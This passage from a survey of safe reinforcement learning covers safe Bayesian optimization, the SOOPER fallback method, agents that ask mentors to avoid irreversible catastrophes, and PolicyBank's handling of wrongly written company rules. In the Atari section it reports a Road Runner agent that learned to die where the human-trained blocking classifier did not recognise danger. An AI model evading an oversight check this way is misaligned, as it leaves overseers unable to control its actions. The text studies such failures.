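where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. In the drone example, a measured score of 5 with an error of at most 0.5 certifies gains within 0.25. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, so the guarantee is certain and not just highly probable. The Gaussian process still decides which certified setting to try next, but a mistake in it can only waste trials.

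Because LoSBO separates safety from exploration, the proof that SafeOpt eventually finds the best reachable setting does not carry over to it. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO sometimes fails to explore properly, although they never saw this in their experiments. The slope bound also has to be right. If the true slope in the example were 20 instead of 10, a gain at the edge of the certified range could score as low as −0.5. Engineers can at least reason about a slope, since it measures how sensitive the machine is to its settings, but they can't safely estimate it by experiment, because the experiments would themselves have to be safe.

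*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) offers another repair, a method that makes no assumptions about the limit but accepts violations at a rate the user chooses. This may suit a film recommender better than a drone. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) keeps the original approach but notes that its guarantee depends in practice on how well the user has set up the statistical model.

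### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch directly to any setting it has certified as safe, but a moving robot has to pass through the places in between. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a Mars rover that doesn't know which ground is safe. Their algorithm sends the rover to a patch of ground only if it can get there and back over safe ground. Like LoSBO, it needs a slope bound and a known safe start. In a simulation based on real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. The algorithm assumes, however, that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it, which a robot on a slippery floor usually has to learn.

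Methods that keep an explicit list of safe settings also work only for simple controllers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and proposes learning a model of how the robot moves and using it to judge which policies are safe. Its algorithm explores for a fixed number of episodes before it tries to do its task well. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at ETH Zurich, removes this separate phase. Its algorithm, SOOPER, works on the task from the first episode and is among the few with both a safety proof and tests on a real robot.

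### The parts of SOOPER

SOOPER starts with a fallback policy trained in a simulator or on old recordings of the robot. In the race-car task described below, this policy takes a wide route around the obstacles.

The second part is a model that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. In the experiments, the model is a group of neural networks trained on the same data. Where the networks' predictions differ, SOOPER treats the model's prediction as uncertain.

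SOOPER also tracks the cost so far in each episode. Before each new action, it forecasts the cost of taking that action and following the fallback policy from then on. The forecast should hold for the worst of all the models that fit the data. Finding that model takes too much computation, so SOOPER uses its best-guess model and adds a penalty at every step in proportion to the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the forecast is at least as high as the true worst-case cost.

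The new action goes ahead if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the forecast for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ is the cost budget. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for less.

Suppose the budget is 10 and all figures are already discounted. If the robot has used 6 and is forecast to use 3 more, the total is 9 and the new action goes ahead. If it has used 8 and is forecast to use 2.5 more, the total of 10.5 exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over.

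The fallback policy takes over in time because the previous test left enough of the budget for it. Suppose that one step earlier the robot had used 7 of its budget and the forecast was 2.8, made up of 1 for the next action and 1.8 for following the fallback policy afterwards. The total of 9.8 was within the budget, so the action went ahead. The robot has now used 8, and switching to the fallback should use about 1.8 more, which still fits.

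The 1.8 is an average, though. If the action left the robot closer to an obstacle than expected, the fallback could add 2.4 instead, bringing the total to 10.4. The forecast takes the worst case over the possible models, but for each model it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

### Exploring inside the model

SOOPER trains new policies in its learned model, where a collision harms nobody. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely do better. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending runs this way, the learner kept triggering the fallback and had no way to learn from it.

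SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, though every real action must still pass the switching test. Data from these visits improves the model, which lowers later forecasts. In the example, suppose 0.9 of the forecast of 2.5 was a penalty for uncertainty. If more data reduced the penalty to 0.2, the forecast would fall to 1.8 and the total to 9.8, and the robot could take an action that previously failed the test.

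A second theorem shows that SOOPER's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, under the same assumptions as the safety theorem and for models that learn fast enough. SOOPER's performance therefore approaches that of the best allowed policy, and the robot doesn't have to spend its early episodes on exploration alone.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Under the theorem, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The theorem requires four assumptions and a condition on the model's accuracy, and the experiments depart from several of them.

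| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve of constant width | The real car has delays in its controls and position measurements |
| The robot's motion, the reward and the cost have known slope bounds | The car's cost jumps from zero to its kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle |
| The RKHS norm of the motion is below a known bound | Neural networks replace the Gaussian process, without such a bound |
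| The fallback policy keeps within the budget under every model that is possible at the start, and costs no more than the best allowed policy from any state | The fallback comes from a simulator or from recorded data |
| The true motion always lies within the model's margins of error (the condition on accuracy) | Differences between the networks' predictions serve as the margins |

Fiedler and colleagues found that users can't check this assumption about the norm. SOOPER applies it to the robot's motion instead of a performance score, but the norm is no easier to find. The proof also requires a specific weight on the uncertainty penalty. That weight includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight by hand in one of their tasks and found that larger weights kept the cost within the budget more consistently but reduced performance.

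The proof also assumes that the fallback policy stays in control from when it takes over until the episode ends. A robot that returns control to the learner as soon as the danger has passed would need a separate proof. Because the theorem is about expected cost, individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states, such as never entering a certain area, for future work.

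For the experiments, then, the theorem explains why the method ought to work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a cart that swings a pole upright and a race car. They trained each fallback policy with altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then let the robot learn under the true physics. In the race-car task, the simulator used to train the fallback left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

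The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same fallback policy. SAILR also hands control to a backup policy when it predicts danger. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for learning within a budget, and neither guarantees safety during training. Each method had five training runs per task. The comparison used the highest cost recorded during training, a stricter measure than the average over training used in *CRAX*. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each task it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. However, each cost figure was an average over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget.

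The theory assumes disturbances that follow a bell curve, so Wendl and colleagues added uniform random errors to the robot's actions, up to a quarter of the largest possible action. SOOPER still stayed within the budget, even though the fallback policies had been trained without these errors. It also stayed within the budget in another test, where it controlled the cart from camera images.

The real robot was a small remote-controlled race car that chose its actions 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The penalty for a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder hits counted for much more, as they do under the squared measure in the first section. Driving out of the test area also carried a penalty.

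With a fallback policy from a simulator, the car eventually earned about twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost over five training runs stayed within the budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car again improved over five training runs and stayed within the budget.

These results are encouraging for a fast robot, but they come from one car on one course. The hardware experiments compare the car only with its own fallback policy, so it is unclear how the other methods would have done. The published costs also don't show how many times the car touched a tyre or how hard, which anyone repairing it would want to know. For a legged robot, the number of falls and the repairs after each would be similarly useful.

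In a follow-up from the same group, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like SOOPER are often too cautious and need careful tuning of the exploration bonus. To check whether a policy is safe, their algorithm draws several possible models at random and accepts the policy only if it stays within a tightened budget in all of them. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot.

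The guarantee holds if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth, but ensuring that can take a huge number of samples. With a norm bound of 3 and a failure chance of 1 percent, the formula requires at least 300 million models for a robot whose state consists of four numbers. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but then the proof no longer covers the robot. Their method also needs a safe policy to start from and a known bound on the error of the initial model.

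### Why common methods go over budget

Most methods for learning within a budget have no fallback policy. They estimate how much of the budget each action will eventually use and rely on that estimate to stay within it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that these estimates tend to be too low, which helps explain the overshoots that *CRAX* recorded in training.

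The error comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. At least one estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so the lower one averages 9, even though neither is biased. A learner that is over its cost limit picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and so picks the one whose cost it has most underestimated. It then uses that estimate to work out the cost of earlier actions, which spreads the error.

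Gao and colleagues checked the estimates of cost, the penalty for unsafe behavior, in two widely used methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared these estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes and found that they were consistently too low in several simulated environments. The underestimates are most harmful when a dangerous action has a high reward, because the action appears to be within the safety limit.

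MICE stores unsafe states that the robot has recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost when estimates become too high, so that the robot doesn't avoid harmless states as well. In experiments, MICE greatly reduced violations at about the same level of performance.

MICE can only store an unsafe state after the robot has been in one, so it reduces repeated violations but can't prevent the first. SOOPER's penalty also applies to states the robot has never visited, where its model is least certain. But unlike MICE, SOOPER needs a safe fallback policy before it starts. For a robot that can survive a few falls, MICE may be good enough.

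### Limits that engineers build in

The 10,000 combinations of gains in the quadrotor experiment included some that were certain to crash it. Berkenkamp and colleagues put them there to test the algorithm, and note that in practice one would leave out settings known to be unsafe. Robot makers do this routinely. The electronics that drive a motor cap its torque, a sensor cuts the power before the motor overheats, and an emergency stop works whatever the software is doing. Manufacturers know these limits from the parts they use, and a robot that learned them by trial and error might burn out a motor to discover a number printed on its data sheet. (For robots that touch people, standards also set limits on force.)

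Friction, payload and balance, by contrast, depend on where and how somebody uses the robot. The manufacturer of a delivery robot can't know how slippery a particular hospital's floors are or what the staff will load onto it. A humanoid's balance depends on its posture, speed and load, all of which keep changing.

Even here, engineers can often write down the limit. They know that the race car must not hit a tyre, but the car has to learn how fast it can take the turn. Similarly, the simulated walking tasks set limits on joint positions or speeds, and the robot has to learn to walk within them. In such cases the robot is learning the consequences of its actions, so a recording of another robot's movements may help it even if the two have different tasks.

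Built-in protection can also conflict with what the robot is doing. Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot roll to a halt but a balancing humanoid fall over. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method for assuming that the system has an emergency stop that can freeze it in any state. A fallback policy can be more useful for balancing robots because it can bring them to a safe position before stopping them.

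A trained fallback can also speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues compared theirs with a hand-written one that only brakes, on a simulated task where the robot had to find a small target. Both kept the robot within the budget, but it learned more slowly with the braking fallback, which stopped it whenever it got into difficulty. The trained fallback, which had practised on a larger target, kept the robot heading for the goal.

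### Making the mistakes somewhere else

All these methods try to avoid violations on the real robot. Developers can instead let the robot break its limits in a laboratory or a simulator. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a crash in a robotics laboratory may be no more than a failed trial. When a few crashes are acceptable, the robot can explore more freely, which may lead to a better policy. It can also cross the unsafe stretches that stop SafeOpt. In the earlier example, a drone that is allowed to crash a few times can find the best gain, 1.3.

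A robot can crash millions of times in a simulator without damaging anything. But the simulator is only useful for learning a limit if it gets the relevant physics right. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the robot can learn a turning speed that never fails in the simulator but makes it slide on the real floor.

A common precaution is to vary the simulated physics at random during training. Wendl and colleagues did this for the fallback policies in their simulated tasks, and added a penalty wherever the versions of the physics led to different outcomes. The robot then avoids actions that are safe only under some versions. The wider the range of variation, the more cautious the policy becomes, so developers have to judge how wrong the simulator could be. If they overestimate the error, the robot hardly moves, and if they underestimate it, the policy may be unsafe.

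SOOPER's theory makes this judgement explicit by requiring a bound on the difference between the simulator and reality, and a fallback policy that is safe for every robot within that bound. In the race-car task, the fallback policy still worked with simulated tyres that its training had ignored, which shows that the simulator can leave out a lot if the policy is cautious enough. With this approach, most of the crashes happen in the simulator, and the real robot has to learn only what the simulator got wrong.

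The bound still has to come from knowledge of the real robot. If developers vary the floor's grip in training but forget the load, a robot stacked with heavy boxes may have a braking distance outside the range the fallback policy was trained for. The learned model may not reveal the danger either, because networks trained only on data from an unloaded robot can all make the same wrong prediction. Their agreement would give SOOPER a low uncertainty estimate, which would keep its penalty low.

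## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The race car in the previous section could touch a tyre, take a penalty and drive on. A surgical robot that cuts an artery cannot try again, and neither can a software agent that deletes the only copy of a customer's records. The researchers discussed in this section call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, whatever its size.

Most guarantees in learning theory do not cover mistakes that cannot be undone, because they assume that the learner can recover from anything. Some proofs assume that every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can always get back. Others assume that somebody resets the system at the start of each episode, or that actions do not affect later situations. Under any of these assumptions, trying every action is a sensible way to find the best one, because the loss from one bad attempt becomes negligible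 over a long run, but this argument fails if the loss never ends.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that is sure to become optimal eventually in every environment a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient because the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. For example, an agent in a pit it cannot escape meets the standard.

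Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 100 times and gained nothing. In some possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the 101st press brings the highest reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it cannot give up on the button. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, and to every sequence of actions that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out. If one of these sequences has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts and is certain to be destroyed in the long run.

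The agent will be destroyed unless it loses the ability to reach anything that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to be safe from harm. Their theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximum reward forever, but the known agents of this type are destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

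Nobody deploys a system with such a guarantee, and the theorem is about an agent that runs forever, so it is little help in predicting what any particular robot will do. It does show that designers of safe agents should not aim for this kind of optimality. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worth taking, much as one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it.

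Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the rate of handovers falls to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a trap with a large, permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

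Only Mentee's exploration is safe, however. When it acts on its own beliefs, a wrong belief can still destroy it.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee that also covers the rounds in which the agent acts alone. In each round the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, and the agent does it. Each action $y_t$ has some probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened already. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

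$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of its chances in each round, so even a small risk per round greatly lowers it over many rounds. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. To have a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 rounds, it would need to keep the risk in each round to about one in a million.

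It isn't enough for the risk to fall over time either. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first round and shrinks with the square root of the round number, reaching one in 10,000 by round 10,000. The average risk approaches zero, as the usual theory requires, but the agent has only a 14 percent chance of lasting that long. Its chance of lasting a million rounds is about two in a billion. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk that the agent adds, compared with the mentor, to approach zero.

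The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor's answers. In practice, people see whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps a few close calls, but not how likely the catastrophe was.

### Rules too irregular to learn

Asking for help only occasionally is not always enough to avoid irreversible mistakes. For example, an agent that reads X-rays might have to either ignore a spot or send the patient for a biopsy. If the right decision varies at random from one narrow band of spot sizes to the next, an answer about one band gives no information about the others. In a band where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

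In a run of a million rounds with 10,000 questions and 100,000 bands, at least 90 percent of the bands never get a question, so the agent makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. In a typical version of Plaut and colleagues' construction, each wrong decision adds an average risk of only one in 400,000, but the agent's chance of getting through the whole run is about a third. With a trillion rounds, 100 million questions and ten billion bands, the agent asks in only one round in 10,000, but its chance of getting through the whole run falls to about four in a million.

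The mentor in this example never makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that even with such a mentor, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough. The alternative is to keep asking at a constant rate for as long as the system is in use.

The worst case depends on the bands getting narrower as the run gets longer. If their number were fixed, the agent could eventually ask about every one. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, and the positive result confirms it. An ordinary online learner receives the right answer after every round and is allowed to make mistakes as long as they become rare. If such a learner could learn to predict the mentor, there is an algorithm for which both the regret (here, how far the agent's survival falls short of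 the mentor's, on a logarithmic scale) and the rate of asking approach zero. A mentor who ignores every spot below a certain size meets this condition, provided the sizes vary with some randomness and nobody picks them to trick the agent.

The agent must know a family of policies that includes the mentor's, but it doesn't need to know any safe action beforehand, unlike the learners with a known safe start in the second section.

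### When to act and when to ask

The algorithm relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, that action should be almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action in situation $x$. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

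where $L$ limits how fast the risk of borrowing an answer can grow with distance. For example, if the mentor decides that a 3 mm spot needs no biopsy, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place probably needs none either.

The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up what that policy would do.
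2. It searches its past questions for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks.

The agent also asks in a few rounds chosen at random, and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted the mentor's answer wrongly.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 mm, and the mentor once ignored a 3 mm spot but has never ignored one above 4 mm. If the agent's policy is to ignore a 3.1 mm spot, the agent goes ahead. If the policy is to ignore a 6 mm spot, the agent asks for help.

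The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the distance rule limits the risk each departure adds. If borrowing an answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk per millimetre, a departure within the threshold adds at most 0.01 points, and 50 departures add at most 0.5. Halving the threshold halves this risk, but the agent then needs about twice as many questions to cover the same range of sizes. The distance rule alone would not be enough, because the agent could be slightly wrong in every round, and over a million rounds those small risks could make catastrophe nearly certain.

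The total extra risk shrinks as the planned run gets longer, even though more rounds give more opportunities for mistakes. This is because an agent planning a longer run uses a smaller threshold, which makes it more cautious from the first round.

### When actions decide what comes next

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to agents such as a delivery robot, which has to make deliveries as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose route determines what it meets next. The X-ray agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it doesn't choose its patients.

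They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner without help can only guess. Some earlier theories, including the lenient standard that Cohen and colleagues examined, avoided the problem by judging the learner only from the position it had reached. The extension compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so if the agent makes the wrong choice, every later round counts against it.

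The proof starts with an ordinary online learner that receives the right answer in every round, then restricts the answers to rounds chosen at random. If the learner receives one answer in ten, the bound on its mistakes becomes roughly ten times as large. Adding the distance rule keeps the harm from each mistake small, so the resulting agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

The last step shows that the same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never observes the risk, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety bound therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions based on entering states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. If the bound on that extra risk is 1 percent over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most the reward from about 100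 rounds on average.

The amount of asking depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers, the bound on questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a run of a million rounds, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of rounds in which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

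With ten numbers, the share would take $10^{22}$ rounds to fall to a tenth. An X-ray image has far more than ten numbers, though a good summary of it might not. These are upper bounds, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve them greatly. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

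### Blocking catastrophic moves in Atari games

Researchers had tried human supervision well before these proofs. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch agents learn three Atari games. Whenever an agent was about to make a catastrophic move, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. The classifier then took over while the agent learned at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

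Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The person could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Many real catastrophes become unavoidable much earlier, and the experiment tested none of these.

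Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. If deaths are independent, an agent with that death rate still has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment on the first level and replaying it than by going on to the second. An earlier version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier did not recognize the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained classifier reduced deaths by a factor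 of 20.

A Pong agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them learned to avoid most of them, but never stopped completely. It seems to have forgotten how bad the forbidden zone was once it stopped going there. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The classifier therefore has to stay in place permanently.

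### What the labelling costs

Saunders and colleagues calculated the supervisor's time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

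Supervision took little time because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken 110 days. A safer agent takes longer to supervise in this way because the person spends nearly all the time waiting for it to attempt a catastrophe.

Harder games would take even more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. More recent agents may need fewer frames, which would shorten the watching time.

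They also suggested that the person watch only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar, but added that whatever decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Much of the later work tries to make the agent itself decide when it needs help. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related method, in which a classifier that detects an unsafe state hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. This policy is a better fallback than a fixed safe move and is much like the fallback policies used in robotics.

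In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also let the agent take control back after asking for help. They compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask across 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best achievable performance, estimated by training an asking policy on the test conditions themselves. The experts were simulated, so the results don't show how many hours a person would have to spend helping.

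### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

The theory requires an agent that can tell when a situation is new to it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using CoinRun, a game where the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

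Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert whenever it was unsure of its next action, and measured its uncertainty in five ways. Asking improved its results, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. An anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal representation of the game did better. But asking at random moments did about as well as the detector, and significantly better than all five uncertainty measures.

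Random asking probably helped because some of the questions came early in the level. It would protect poorly against a catastrophe that depends on a single moment, because an agent that asks in 10 percent of steps would not ask at that moment nine times out of ten.

The agent's internal representation seems to contain no information about the coin. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so it didn't need to detect the coin. Trinh and colleagues checked this by training two idealized policies for asking for help on the test levels. One received the screen as input, and it asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it asked more often when the coin was absent. An agent trained on more varied material might well represent the coin, but its representation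 would still lack whatever its training had let it ignore.

Plaut, a co-author of the CoinRun study, acknowledges the gap between the theory and such results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* compares the algorithm's need for perfect distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which it calls a major open problem.

### Measuring similarity

Even an agent that notices every difference has to know which differences matter. If the risk jumps for any spot above 3 mm, it is dangerous to treat a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one. Plaut and colleagues answer that a suitable description of the situation would place those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct that description or know $L$. It only needs to be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant question, which they argue is easier.

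If an agent decides when to ask for help by measuring how far a new input is from familiar ones, those distances have to reflect the danger. For a software agent, a command that deletes one record and a command that deletes all of them may differ by a single character. A measure based on the text would treat them as nearly identical, and the agent would go ahead without asking. Plaut and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance in a way that satisfies their assumption. They also prove that their positive result fails without it. A designer who can't find a sensible measure therefore needs another source of information about the danger.

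### Relying on the mentor

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, an agent that copies them perfectly has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps people should avoid the application.

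The mentor's policy also has to stay the same, but people get tired. Researchers made labelling mistakes in Road Runner even though they had designed the experiment and were judging a simple game.

The mentor's task also matters. In *Trial without Error*, the person had to recognize when the agent's proposed move was dangerous. Cohen and colleagues doubt that mentors can always do this, since a complicated and unfamiliar plan may look harmless. They prefer to ask the mentor to act, because a person may avoid a dangerous plan simply by never thinking of it. Plaut and colleagues' agent likewise asks what the mentor would do. This protects it from plans whose danger the mentor would not recognize, but only in the rounds when it asks.

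Finally, the mentor has to answer in time. In the theory, the agent can wait for an answer in every round, and Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the supervisor. At 0.8 seconds per judgement, the race car in the previous section would have chosen 48 actions before the first answer arrived. Saunders and colleagues accept that their method does not suit inherently fast tasks. For some slower tasks, they suggest that the system could block an unfamiliar action and let a person review it later. This works only if doing nothing in the meantime is safe.

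Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also recognize that a mentor may not always be available. They want to study agents that learn caution from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as a person might become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. That could help where milder accidents tend to come before a catastrophe, but an agent may get no such warning before it deletes the only copy of a database.

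## Company rules that are written down wrongly

A company can prevent some accidents of this kind by telling its agent in advance what it must not do. A ban on deleting customer records takes one sentence, and an agent that has read it doesn't have to learn the rule from a mentor or a bad experience. Most companies already have rulebooks written for human staff, but the text of a rule may differ from what the company wants. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose rules let its agent offer a $50 certificate per passenger if a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking. According to the paper, the airline meant to compensate every eligible customer on a delayed flight, but an agent that follows the text gives nothing to those who keep their booking.

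### Breaking a rule and obeying a wrong one

Choi and colleagues call it an execution failure when an agent breaks this airline's written rule, for example by paying a customer whose flight was on time. They call it an alignment failure when the agent obeys the written rule in a case where the airline requires something else.

Execution failures and wrong rules need different remedies. A more capable model should make fewer execution failures, but it may follow a wrong rule more closely. Software that blocks forbidden actions doesn't help with a wrong rule either, because it enforces the rule as written.

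Suppose that the written rules and the company's real requirements each either allow or forbid every action $a$ in every situation $s$. The gap between them is the set of cases where they disagree:

$$\text{Gap} = \{(s, a) : \text{written}(s, a) \ne \text{required}(s, a)\}$$

For the airline, the gap contains every case where an eligible customer complains about a delay and wants to keep the booking. The written rule is too strict here, so obeying it adds regret but no violations. If a rule is too loose, an agent that obeys it commits violations without any sign that it has.

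### Three kinds of gap

Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in τ-bench, a widely used test in which simulated customers talk to an agent that has a rulebook and tools for changing bookings or orders. Some of the expected answers in τ-bench contradict the rulebook. Other researchers had treated these answers as mistakes, but Choi and colleagues treated them as what the company requires and the rulebook as wrong. They sorted the contradictions into three kinds.

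The first kind is ambiguous scope, where a reader mistakes a list of examples for a complete one. The airline's travel insurance pays a full refund if the customer cancels "given health or weather reasons". In one task, a customer wants to cancel all future flights longer than four hours for some other reason. The agent should cancel the insured ones, but an agent that reads the list literally refuses.

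A rule can also lack an exception it needs. An online shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. One customer receives a broken office chair and wants an identical replacement. Under the rule, the agent can offer only a different version of the chair.

The compensation rule wrongly requires that the customer ask to change the delayed booking. In the task for this rule, a customer booking a new flight complains about a delay on an earlier one. The expected answer is a $50 certificate, although the customer never asked to change the earlier booking.

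### How PolicyBank revises a rule

PolicyBank is a memory that the agent consults alongside its tools. It changes how the agent interprets the rules without changing the rulebook or the model. It works in four steps.

1. Before the first conversation, a language model reads the rulebook, the tool descriptions and the layout of the database, and writes a set of entries. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists when it applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do.
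2. During a conversation, the agent looks up the entries that bear on the customer's request. It can look again if the customer changes the subject.
3. Afterwards, a tester whom the company trusts marks the result as right or wrong and explains what the agent should have done.
4. A second model compares the conversation, the feedback and the current entries. It then adds an entry, revises one, or leaves them alone.

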